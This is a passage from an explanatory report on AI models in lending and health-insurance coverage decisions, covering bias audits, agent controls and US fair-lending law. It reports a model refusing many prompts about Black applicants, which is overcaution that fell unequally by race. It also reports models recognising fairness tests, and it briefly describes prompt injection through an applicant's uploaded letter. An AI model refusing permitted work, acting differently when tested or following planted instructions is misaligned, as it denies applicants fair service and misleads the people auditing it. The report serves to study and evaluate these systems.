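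The alphabet made a large difference. Models flagged 92.4% of transfers when the name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. The results for names in Latin letters are more realistic, because US bank statements normally print names that way. With Latin letters, the models flagged 46.4% of transfers with Spanish and French names and 52.9% of those with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names. Together, these rates imply a gap of about 35 percentage points from English names, which is still large. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the personal names in Latin letters, so the bias is avoidable.

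Company names produced an even wider average gap, 64.9 points without CRIT. CRIT widened this gap for two models, from 70 to 78 points for Claude and from 64 to 84 for Kimi.

The team used only ten names per language, and the word "could" may lead a model to include doubtful cases. The test also measured flags on deposits, whereas a paired-name audit changes the name on a whole application and compares the loan decisions. A flag is not a refusal, but a lender may well ask for more paperwork about a deposit that looks foreign. An applicant whose parents have Chinese names could then wait longer for a mortgage than one whose parents sent the same money under English names.

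The team also tested transfers through informal networks such as hawala, which many low-income migrant workers use. On questions unrelated to foreign payments, Gemini picked out these transfers 23 points more often than transfers through non-US payment services, while Claude picked them out 7 points less often.

### The same applicant in another format

An agent that judges applicants as well as collecting their details may give different answers depending on how the data is formatted. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten open language models from 2023 and 2024, two of them trained specifically for finance. They gave the models the same loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats. One format listed labels and values, such as "age: 32, sex: female", and another put the same details in an ordinary sentence.

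When the records were formatted as labels and values, no language model predicted outcomes as well as a basic logistic regression. The comparison favored the regression, which had learned from 80% of each country's records, while the language models had seen no examples. In other formats a few models narrowly beat the regression, but no format was best in every case. The finance models did best on the German records with plain lists or text, and a large Llama model did best on the Ghanaian records with full sentences.

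Giving the models between two and eight worked examples improved their F1 scores by 4.9% to 59.6%, but sometimes made their decisions less fair. On the Ghanaian data with eight examples, some formats produced a gap of more than 10 percentage points between the approval rates of creditworthy men and women. Without examples, some models showed no gender gap at all, but this is weak evidence of fairness because models often gave every applicant the same answer.

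Azime and colleagues report accuracy and gender gaps for each format, but not how many applicants would have gone from approval to refusal when the format changed. Newer models may be less sensitive to format. Even so, a lender should probably retest its decisions whenever an engineer changes how one program passes data to the next, since that could affect applicants whose finances haven't changed. The researchers recommend keeping a well-tested conventional model as a baseline and using language models only as decision support until they beat that baseline on both accuracy and fairness.

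### What lenders say their agents may do

In Rocket Companies' *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Varun Krishna told investors that AI now determines whether clients qualify, follows up with them and reviews their documents. The company launched fully digital pre-approvals for home buyers in February 2026, and Krishna said a buyer could get a letter within minutes without a loan officer's help. This gives the system real authority, though a pre-approval is not a final loan decision. Krishna didn't say which of these steps use a language model and which follow fixed rules.

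Better, an online lender, announced a "conversational credit decision engine" inside ChatGPT in March 2026. Its agents read an applicant's documents, apply the guidelines of more than 45 mortgage investors and return a "decision-ready status" to the lending team. This suggests that a person still approves the loan. But in the same announcement, Better credits another of its agents, Betsy, with "delivering approvals", so it isn't clear whether a person or an agent makes the final decision.

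Pavan Agarwal, chief executive of Sun West Mortgage, says that the company's AngelAi system makes the lending decision itself and calls in a person when its confidence is low, according to Radar Online's *Pavan Agarwal Is Testing How Much of a Mortgage Decision AI Can Make* (2026). The article is uncritical and cites no independent check. Some traditional banks are more cautious. WTOP News' *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026) reports that Univest Bank uses AI to summarise complicated tax returns but leaves the decision to a person.

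The lenders' figures mostly measure speed and cost. Krishna said Rocket had handled the same loan volume as in early 2022 with half the staff. Better gives a median underwriting time of 2 minutes 24 seconds, against an industry average of 21 days. This comparison is misleading if the 21 days include waiting for documents, as they presumably do. Better's own customers close their loans in three weeks at best. NMP's *Better Loan Volume Surges 89% As Tinman AI Partnerships Fuel Growth* reports that the company's operations labour cost per loan fell from $1,268 to $719 in a year. But Better also funded 69% more loans, and higher volume alone can reduce the cost per loan.

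Neither Krishna's prepared remarks nor Better's announcement gives an error rate. MortarBench does, and it is closer to an independent measurement despite Tidalwave's commercial interest. Its scores can't be applied directly to Rocket or Better, because a lender's system may have fixed checks that catch a model's mistakes, but it also has to read scanned documents, which are messier than the data files in the test. Evidence is often missing outside lending too. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which 25 of 30 deployed agents had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing.

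### Permissions, stopping rules, logs and hand-over

Engineers have proposed several controls for agents in regulated work, but the proposals don't include tests on loan files. One way to judge each control is by whether it would have prevented the mistake about the sister's rent.

The lender could have limited the agent's permissions so that it could read the application form but not change the applicant's answers. The $400 would then have appeared in the agent's list but not on the form, leaving the conflict visible. Safin and Balta recommend building such limits into the tool itself, so that it rejects a forbidden change whatever the model attempts. This also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a document, such as a letter the applicant uploads. Permissions can't establish whether an allowed entry is true, though, so an agent allowed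 to write its own list of debts could still write a wrong one.

A lender can also make the agent keep its decisions as drafts until someone releases them. This would have delayed the refusal without correcting it.

Stopping rules set a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must give up control. The hospital agent designed by Arora and colleagues would stop if chart data stayed missing for two hours. In lending, a similar rule could end repeated requests for the same document. It would not have helped this applicant, because the agent finished normally without reaching any such limit.

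Safin and Balta describe two ways of handing a case to a person. In one, escalation, the agent decides when it needs help. This saves staff time but depends on the agent recognising when it is having difficulty, and the CRIT results suggest that agents can fail to do so. The prompt reserved a rating of 5 for transactions that required no assumptions, but Gemini gave a 5 to at least one wrong transaction in 29.3% of list questions. If AngelAi's confidence scores are similarly unreliable, many errors would never reach a person.

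A checkpoint sends every case to a person at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. A lender could require a checkpoint before every refusal. That would have saved this application only if the underwriter had opened the bank statement as well as the memo.

Action logs record what the agent read, changed and sent. They can make errors much easier to correct, though they don't prevent them. If the log linked the $750 of obligations to individual transactions, an employee handling a complaint could find the rent payment in a minute. A log of only the final figures would be little use. Safin and Balta warn that errors by a subordinate agent are harder to attribute, so when several agents share the work, the log has to cover what each one did with the file.

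Another of their examples, a system that matches people with public funding programmes, shows applicants the profile it has extracted from their project description and lets them correct it before the search begins. A mortgage lender could do the same with the list of debts, and this applicant would have recognised the $400 immediately. She would have less reason to correct a mistake in her favour, so the lender would still have to check for overstated income and missing debts itself.

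## Testing lending systems for discrimination

A lender can't show that its software treats racial groups fairly just by leaving race out of the inputs. US law generally forbids lenders to use race in credit decisions, and most scoring models don't include it as an input. Large gaps between groups can still appear, either because other inputs carry information about race or because the model is less accurate for some groups.

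### How a race-blind model can disadvantage a group

Suppose a student lender scores applicants on income, debts, repayment history and the average default rate at the college they attended. If Black students more often attend colleges with high default rates, including that rate lowers their scores, even when they have good salaries and no missed payments. The college default rate is a proxy, a neutral feature that carries information about a protected trait. Deleting it may not help much, because a flexible model can recover some of the same information from the applicant's address and loan amount.

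A proxy can also be a real sign of risk. A tester can check whether the college figure still predicts default within each racial group after controlling for income and repayment history. If it doesn't, the lender gains little by using it.

The other cause is unequal accuracy. Blattner and Nelson found that US credit scores are less accurate for minority mortgage applicants. In this invented example, a lender uses the same model and cut-off to assess 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

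| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 720 (80%) | 480 (60%) |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Approved among those who would default | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| All approved | 740 (74%) | 520 (52%) |

The approval-rate ratio is 52/74, or 0.70. If the model identified good borrowers in group B as well as it does in group A, it would approve 680 group B applicants, and the ratio would rise to 0.92. The difference in repayment rates therefore explains only 6 of the 22 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. A real lender can't complete this table because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

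*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that US government underwriting systems approve minority mortgage applicants less often, even though the systems aren't given applicants' race. These applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home. Such risk factors explain most of the gap in lenders' refusal rates. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remains, part of which reflects risks that the researchers couldn't observe directly.

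Human discretion may be worse than automated underwriting. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when the same loan officer handled both. With automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller but the gaps in cost were slightly larger. A lender that tests only its approvals could therefore miss a problem in its prices.

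### Ratios and less discriminatory alternatives

Analysts often treat an approval ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines and is a rough screen rather than a legal boundary. The result also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the approval ratio is 0.94, well above the threshold, but the second group is refused four times as often.

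A lender must know which group each applicant belongs to in order to calculate the ratio. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race for later analysis, though they can't use it in the decision. For most other loans, lenders aren't allowed to ask about race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates carry over into the ratio.

A low ratio doesn't settle a disparate-impact claim. The lender can answer that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default, and the challenger can then point to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that serves the same need about as well with a smaller gap. Lenders can search for one themselves before anyone sues. They retrain the model many times with different features, weights or settings, then compare accuracy and approval ratios at the same total number of approvals. The student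 lender's search might produce these results, again invented:

| Model | AUC | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.780 | 74% | 52% | 0.70 |
| Replaces the college figure with two years of bank records | 0.778 | 69% | 57% | 0.83 |
| Uses only income and current debts | 0.735 | 66% | 60% | 0.91 |

The second model is an easy choice if the figures hold up. The third has a smaller gap but is noticeably worse at ranking borrowers, and there is no fixed amount of accuracy that a lender must give up to narrow the gap. The lender should also retest the chosen model on new applicants, because after hundreds of attempts on the same data, the smallest gap will be partly due to chance.

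The search is for one model to use for all applicants. A lender could close the gap faster by giving group B a lower cut-off, but that would use race in the decision, which is disparate treatment.

### Audits of language models

A language model has no short list of weights to examine, and it can respond to anything in an applicant's file, including the name. Researchers therefore use paired audits, which compare the model's responses to applications that are identical except for a signal of the applicant's race. These audits test for disparate treatment, while the ratio of approval rates between groups screens for disparate impact.

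In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining a credit score of 640, 715 or 790 with a line giving the applicant's race as Black or white. In April 2024, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the leading models, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. According to the August 2025 version of the paper, the model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often and gave them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher than white applicants with otherwise identical applications.

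The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the gap was 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.47 percentage points in interest rates. That interest gap would cost a borrower with an average loan about $35,700 over 30 years. All eight models in the study recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Their approval gaps varied more, partly because the two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone.

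When applications had no race line and only a distinctively Black or white name, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. Naming the city with the state's highest share of Black residents, rather than the lowest, raised the interest rate by 0.06 points. When the researchers restored the race line and told the model to use no bias, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well.

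The model's penalty for Black applicants was also poor underwriting, because Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of approved loans fell behind on payments at similar rates. After adjustment for credit risk, the model charged Black borrowers more only when it had information on their race, and the real lenders did not charge them more.

A later mortgage audit, Tripathy and Buckmann's *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), found no such gap in decisions. It used 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a Black- or white-associated name. Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the white-named ones. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, which favored each group about equally often. An approval gap above about 0.8 percentage points is therefore unlikely, so Gemma probably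 didn't share even the modest name effect that Bowen and colleagues had found in GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 also treated the two groups alike.

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, then measured the average difference between Gemma's internal numbers for Black-named and white-named applications at each layer. The difference grew until the second-to-last layer and nearly vanished in the last one. When they multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the middle layers, Gemma refused almost all of the 32 white-named applications it had previously approved. Shifting Black-named applications in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 the asymmetry went the other way, and in Llama 3.1 the method didn't reliably reverse decisions.

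This shows that information about the names could affect a decision, but ordinary applications don't involve a fortyfold push. A comparison using names from a single racial group changed far fewer decisions, which supports the interpretation that race caused the effect, although the internal differences were also smaller to begin with. Brief, deliberate retraining of a tiny part of Gemma was enough to create a large racial gap. This finding matters more in practice, because it means a lender that customises a model after an audit can't assume that the old result still applies.

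An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this happened elsewhere. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They gave 12 basic profiles in each field 40 different names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time.

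The test did not detect discrimination. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings leaned slightly toward Black names, by about 0.05 of a point. Being listed first mattered at least as much, raising a candidate by about 0.11 of a place.

The headline overstates the result for lending. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding known biases to the triage rankings, and it reliably detected only the large ones. In lending, the ranking test could have missed a penalty of 0.13 of a place, about twice the largest one in the charity study. The ratings were more conclusive. In all three fields, they ruled out an effect as large as the charity study's.

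*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) varied writing style instead of names, and tested decisions about complaints instead of loans. Two language models rewrote 1,000 US consumer finance complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, regions, levels of education and social backgrounds. Three systems then decided whether each complaint should receive no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Complaints that sounded as if they came from older, college-educated or wealthier people did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point.

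Individual decisions were much less stable. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate. It awarded money in 11.4% of cases, and if it had done so at random, two versions would have got different decisions about 20% of the time, so its inconsistency was nearly a third of what random decisions would produce. Some rewrites did change a relevant fact, and two other models flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of them for this, but the instability persisted among the rewrites that passed the check. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's education gap, but it reversed two gaps in another system and didn't make individual decisions more stable.

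### Why the audits disagree

The largest gap, 8.5 points, came from Bowen and colleagues, who tested the oldest models and stated the applicant's race. The two later audits used only names, so the fair comparison is with the 1.3-point name effect. Developers may also have reduced bias since 2024, but no one ran all the models on the same applications, so the audits can't show how much of the difference is due to less biased models.

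The studies also measured different outcomes. All eight models in the 2024 experiment gave Black applicants higher interest rates, including models with little or no approval gap. The later mortgage and lending audits didn't measure interest rates. Approval decisions change only for applicants near the cut-off, so a current model could pass those audits and still charge some groups more. The model could also make mistakes at an earlier step, as in MortarBench, where models flagged deposits as foreign because of the sender's name.

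An audit can itself create an apparent gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black-named candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower. This was because the sample happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. On the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

Another problem is that models can recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for racially distinctive names, and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without prompting. They also ranked the four candidates equal every time. The models gave equal ranks when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed too, and called those requests fairness tests just as often, so the equal ranks are not clear evidence of good behaviour put on for the test. Equal ranks in such a test do not show how a model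 would choose between real applicants, who are never identical.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other sets by varying the candidates' quality as well as their names. In answer to an open-ended question, the models identified only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. The figure rose to 70% with a multiple-choice question, but it was 74% for sets with no racial contrast, so the question was probably leading. Because the models seldom appeared to recognize the disguised sets as tests, their rankings of those sets are better evidence, and they showed no detectable racial penalty.

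A model can recognize that race shouldn't affect lending and still treat applicants unequally. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus answered almost every prompt about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants. Its refusals often included a statement that race shouldn't be a factor in lending. If such a refusal delays an applicant's file, the applicant still gets worse service because of race.

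### The 2026 change in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in all kinds of lending. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, published a revision, effective 21 July, that removed disparate impact.

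The Bureau bases its argument on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws partly because those laws refer to the effects of a practice, and the Bureau finds no such phrase in ECOA. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau also points out that the Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows such claims. The change follows a 2025 executive order by President Trump that told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement lower priority, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026).

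Critics reply that Congress meant ECOA to cover disparate impact, and they can cite committee reports from the mid-1970s that endorsed the test courts were then using in employment cases. The text of the law probably favours the Bureau, but the critics still have some chance in court because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

The economic case for the rule is weak. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the Bureau expects lenders to save on compliance but has no data to quantify the savings. The Bureau also concedes that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*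 (2026).

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B rule in a suit filed in Washington on 27 May. Two of the four are companies that sell fair-lending analysis, so they have a commercial stake in the case. In August the plaintiffs added a claim that the Bureau had failed to consult other regulators (National Law Review, *NFHA Amends Challenge to CFPB's Regulation B Rule*, 2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). In November the Bureau told the judge that the challenge was largely a policy disagreement (Perera, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, 2026). The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers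 filed a second suit in Boston on 29 October, according to an announcement on behalf of their lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

### What lenders still have reason to test

Mortgage lenders remain exposed to disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows such claims, and the CFPB can't change that by amending Regulation B. The revision matters most for car loans, credit cards and student loans, which the act doesn't cover.

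States have their own laws against credit discrimination. Illinois's Human Rights Act bans discrimination in loans and credit cards, and in December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that apply to lenders. ECOA bars the CFPB from overriding a state credit-discrimination law that gives applicants greater protection. A lender that operates nationally may therefore find it simpler to test one model everywhere than to keep separate procedures for each state.

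The student lender in the example above resembles Earnest, a student loan company whose $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts was announced in July 2025 by the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. She also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants based on immigration status and sent inaccurate adverse action notices. Earnest agreed to test its models regularly for fair lending and to adopt written policies for them. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the college default rate was a justified measure of risk. The state relied partly on its own consumer protection law, which the federal revision doesn't change.

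If a court strikes down the new rule, lenders that followed it may still escape liability for the period when it was in force. ECOA protects anyone who acts in good faith on an official regulation that is later invalidated, and National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that this would limit any revived claims mostly to future conduct. But the protection wouldn't cover claims under other laws, or a lender that kept using an untested model after the ruling.

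Disparate treatment also remains illegal under ECOA. If a language model gives a worse answer because an applicant's name sounds Black, the lender may be treating that applicant differently because of race, even though nobody intended it. Courts haven't settled how to judge intent when a model makes the distinction, and a lender would be unwise to risk becoming the test case. Lenders also have a financial reason to test for this, since marking applicants down for something that doesn't predict default turns away good customers or overcharges them until they go elsewhere.

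A useful test would run paired applications through the whole system, from document reading to the final price, with applicants who differ in quality so that the comparison isn't obvious. The tester should first plant a known bias to find out how small a gap the method can detect. Submitting the same application in several wordings is also worthwhile, because a system can make many inconsistent decisions even when the average gap is zero.

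## Software that decides which care an insurer pays for

A health insurer can review a treatment that has already begun and stop paying for it, whereas a lender normally decides once, before it pays out any money. Patients often face these reviews after leaving hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and physical therapy, because nobody knows on the first day how long recovery will take. Since July 2019, the American insurer UnitedHealth has used a program called nH Predict to estimate recovery time for some customers. Patients and their families are suing, and the court filings describe in unusual detail how staff use the program's predictions.

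These customers have Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are at least 65 or have disabilities. The government pays for treatment directly in traditional Medicare, but in Medicare Advantage a private insurer provides the benefits under a contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

### From nH Predict's estimate to a refusal

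UnitedHealth Group gives its account of the nH Predict program in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital and uses the program for patients in skilled nursing facilities. nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay, likely recovery, intensity of therapy, need for help at discharge and chance of returning to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after leaving the facility.

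The company is much vaguer about the program's inputs. It says the estimates draw on past experience with similar patients, which suggests that the program compares a new patient's characteristics with old records. Its description does not list those characteristics or give a formula. UnitedHealth also opposed the plaintiffs' request for documents about the program's design, arguing that they were irrelevant to a contract dispute.

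Suppose nH Predict estimates that a woman with a broken hip will stay 17 days. A care coordinator, a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist, can use the estimate to arrange home care or order safety equipment in time, and to choose the date of the next coverage review, perhaps day 15. On that day the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor. Only a medical director can refuse care, and UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. In February 2026 naviHealth had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

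To qualify for Medicare coverage of a nursing facility stay, a patient must, among other things, need daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide. The 17-day estimate doesn't show whether the woman still needs that care, which depends on her own condition. If 17 days is the median, half of similar patients stayed longer. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the predictions of a model trained on them would reflect old coverage decisions as well as recovery.

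Even if doctors decide every refusal, as UnitedHealth says, the program's estimate could still shorten patients' coverage by affecting when they decide. A review on day 15 instead of day 22 gives the insurer a chance to stop paying a week sooner. The company says that coordinators remain responsible for the schedule and use their own clinical judgement, and that they stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023.

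### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth stopped covering his care after about 19 days. His estate is a plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023. Most of the other plaintiffs had 8 to 19 days of coverage before a refusal, and one man had none.

UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey et al., 2026) argues that the company broke this promise by letting the recommendations of its nH Predict software dictate the outcome. The motion alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from those recommendations. It also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay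 rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all of this, including the claim about discipline. The large rise in denials doesn't show how much the program contributed, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and procedures at the same time as its software, and the pandemic disrupted hospital care during the same years. Comparing types of facility would help, because naviHealth also reviews stays in inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. If denials rose as steeply there, the program is probably not the main cause.

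On 13 February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract continue. In June 2025 he confirmed that these claims concern only the terms of UnitedHealth's policy documents. The court will therefore decide whether the company kept its promise about who makes coverage decisions. It won't rule on whether Lokken or anyone else needed more time in a nursing facility.

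UnitedHealth then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors. The court refused and on 9 March 2026 ordered the company to hand over a much wider range of documents, some dating back to January 2017. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, these include analyses of nH Predict, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, reviewers' pay and performance evaluations, and records of the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. The court wanted the older records as a baseline for showing how policies and staff incentives changed after the program was introduced.

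UnitedHealth filed its latest answer on 4 September 2026, before the court had decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Why reversals on appeal don't give an error rate

The lawsuit is best known for the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. In a January 2026 motion, the plaintiffs also said that appeals reversed more than 80% of prior authorization denials. UnitedHealth disputes that figure for its own denials. If the 90% also comes from appeals, it is a reversal rate among people who appealed, who may be a small and unusual minority.

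Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 20 patients appeal and 18 win, a reversal rate of 90%. If every appeal reaches the right answer, at least 18 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. The other 980 were not appealed, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if all of those were right, to 99.8%, if all were wrong. In general, if a is the share of refusals that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed, the error rate lies between ar and ar + (1 − a). This range narrows only when more people appeal. Lenders have the same gap in what they know about the applicants they refuse.

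The overall error rate is hard to place within this range. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, or may die before they can.

A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean the refusal was an error, because the doctor may have sent a missing scan with the appeal, or the patient may have got worse after the first decision. An appeal can also uphold a refusal that was wrong. Even a true error rate for refusals wouldn't be an error rate for nH Predict, which estimates a length of stay and doesn't issue refusals. Judging the program itself would also require checking its estimates for the patients whose care the insurer approved.

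The best evidence would be a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed. Independent doctors would apply Medicare's rules to the records available at the time, without seeing the original decision or the program's estimate. With 400 cases, the result would be accurate to within about five percentage points. UnitedHealth has offered the plaintiffs a sample of records for the proposed class, which could serve this purpose if it is random.

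To find out whether nH Predict caused the errors, the researchers would also need the estimate, the review date and the decision for each patient. A cluster of refusals just before the predicted discharge date would be suspicious but not conclusive, since refusals could also cluster there if the program accurately predicted when patients stop needing care. A stronger test would hide the estimate from randomly chosen coordinators and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other coordinators' patients.

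### A WISeR request from submission to decision

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until recently. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. In each state, one private technology company reviews the prior authorization requests.

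A doctor in Washington who wants to give a patient a steroid injection in the spine, for example, sends a request to the vendor's website or through a regional Medicare contractor, with the diagnosis, recent notes, scans, earlier treatments and the reason for the injection. The vendor compares these with Medicare's published coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. An approved request gets a tracking number for the doctor to put on the bill. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient.

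Software may not refuse the request without review by a clinician with relevant expertise. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence as many times as necessary and ask to discuss the case with a reviewing clinician. The doctor can also give the injection anyway, after warning the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. Only a denied bill can be formally appealed, so patients who can't risk having to pay for the injection must rely on resubmission.

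Doctors may also skip prior authorization. The vendor then reviews the bill after the patient has been treated but before Medicare pays it.

### Paying vendors from refused care

In this Medicare pilot, CMS pays each vendor a percentage of the savings from its reviews, so a vendor earns nothing from an approval. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, points out that the contractors that normally process Medicare bills instead recover the cost of their reviews. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot, puts the vendors' share at up to 25% in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. It also reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

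CMS argues that the contract discourages wrongful refusals. Vendors bear the cost of every resubmission, earn at most one payment per patient and lose that payment if a later appeal succeeds. CMS audits their decisions, cuts their pay if their quality scores are poor and can remove a vendor that is often wrong.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records on WISeR, found that low quality scores cut a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10% (EFF, 2026). A vendor with the full 10% cut could make up the loss by refusing about 11% more care of similar value (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). This assumes that the extra refusals survive any resubmission or appeal and that the vendor keeps its contract.

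Resubmissions and appeals make some refusals unprofitable, but a vendor earns as much from a wrong refusal that the patient accepts as from a correct one. This gives vendors a reason to refuse care to patients who are unlikely to contest the decision. No evidence shows that any vendor has trained software to do this, but CMS should check by auditing uncontested refusals.

### Refusals and delays in the first months

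EFF's records show that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports a 47% approval rate for one contractor in that state through 30 March.

Approvals were more common in Texas. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that 62% of requests there passed at first and 84% had passed after a doctor's review. On those figures, doctors approved about 58% of the requests that had initially failed, so they were clearly doing more than confirming the first answer. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, but CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected misuse, so it would expect a lower rate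 even from accurate reviewers.

CMS's letters to vendors, which EFF also obtained, describe many failures that had little to do with medical judgement.

| State | Vendor | Early problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters to doctors or patients when CMS wrote on 27 February |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Website still not working on 5 February, after an extension |
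| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and denial patterns that CMS questioned |

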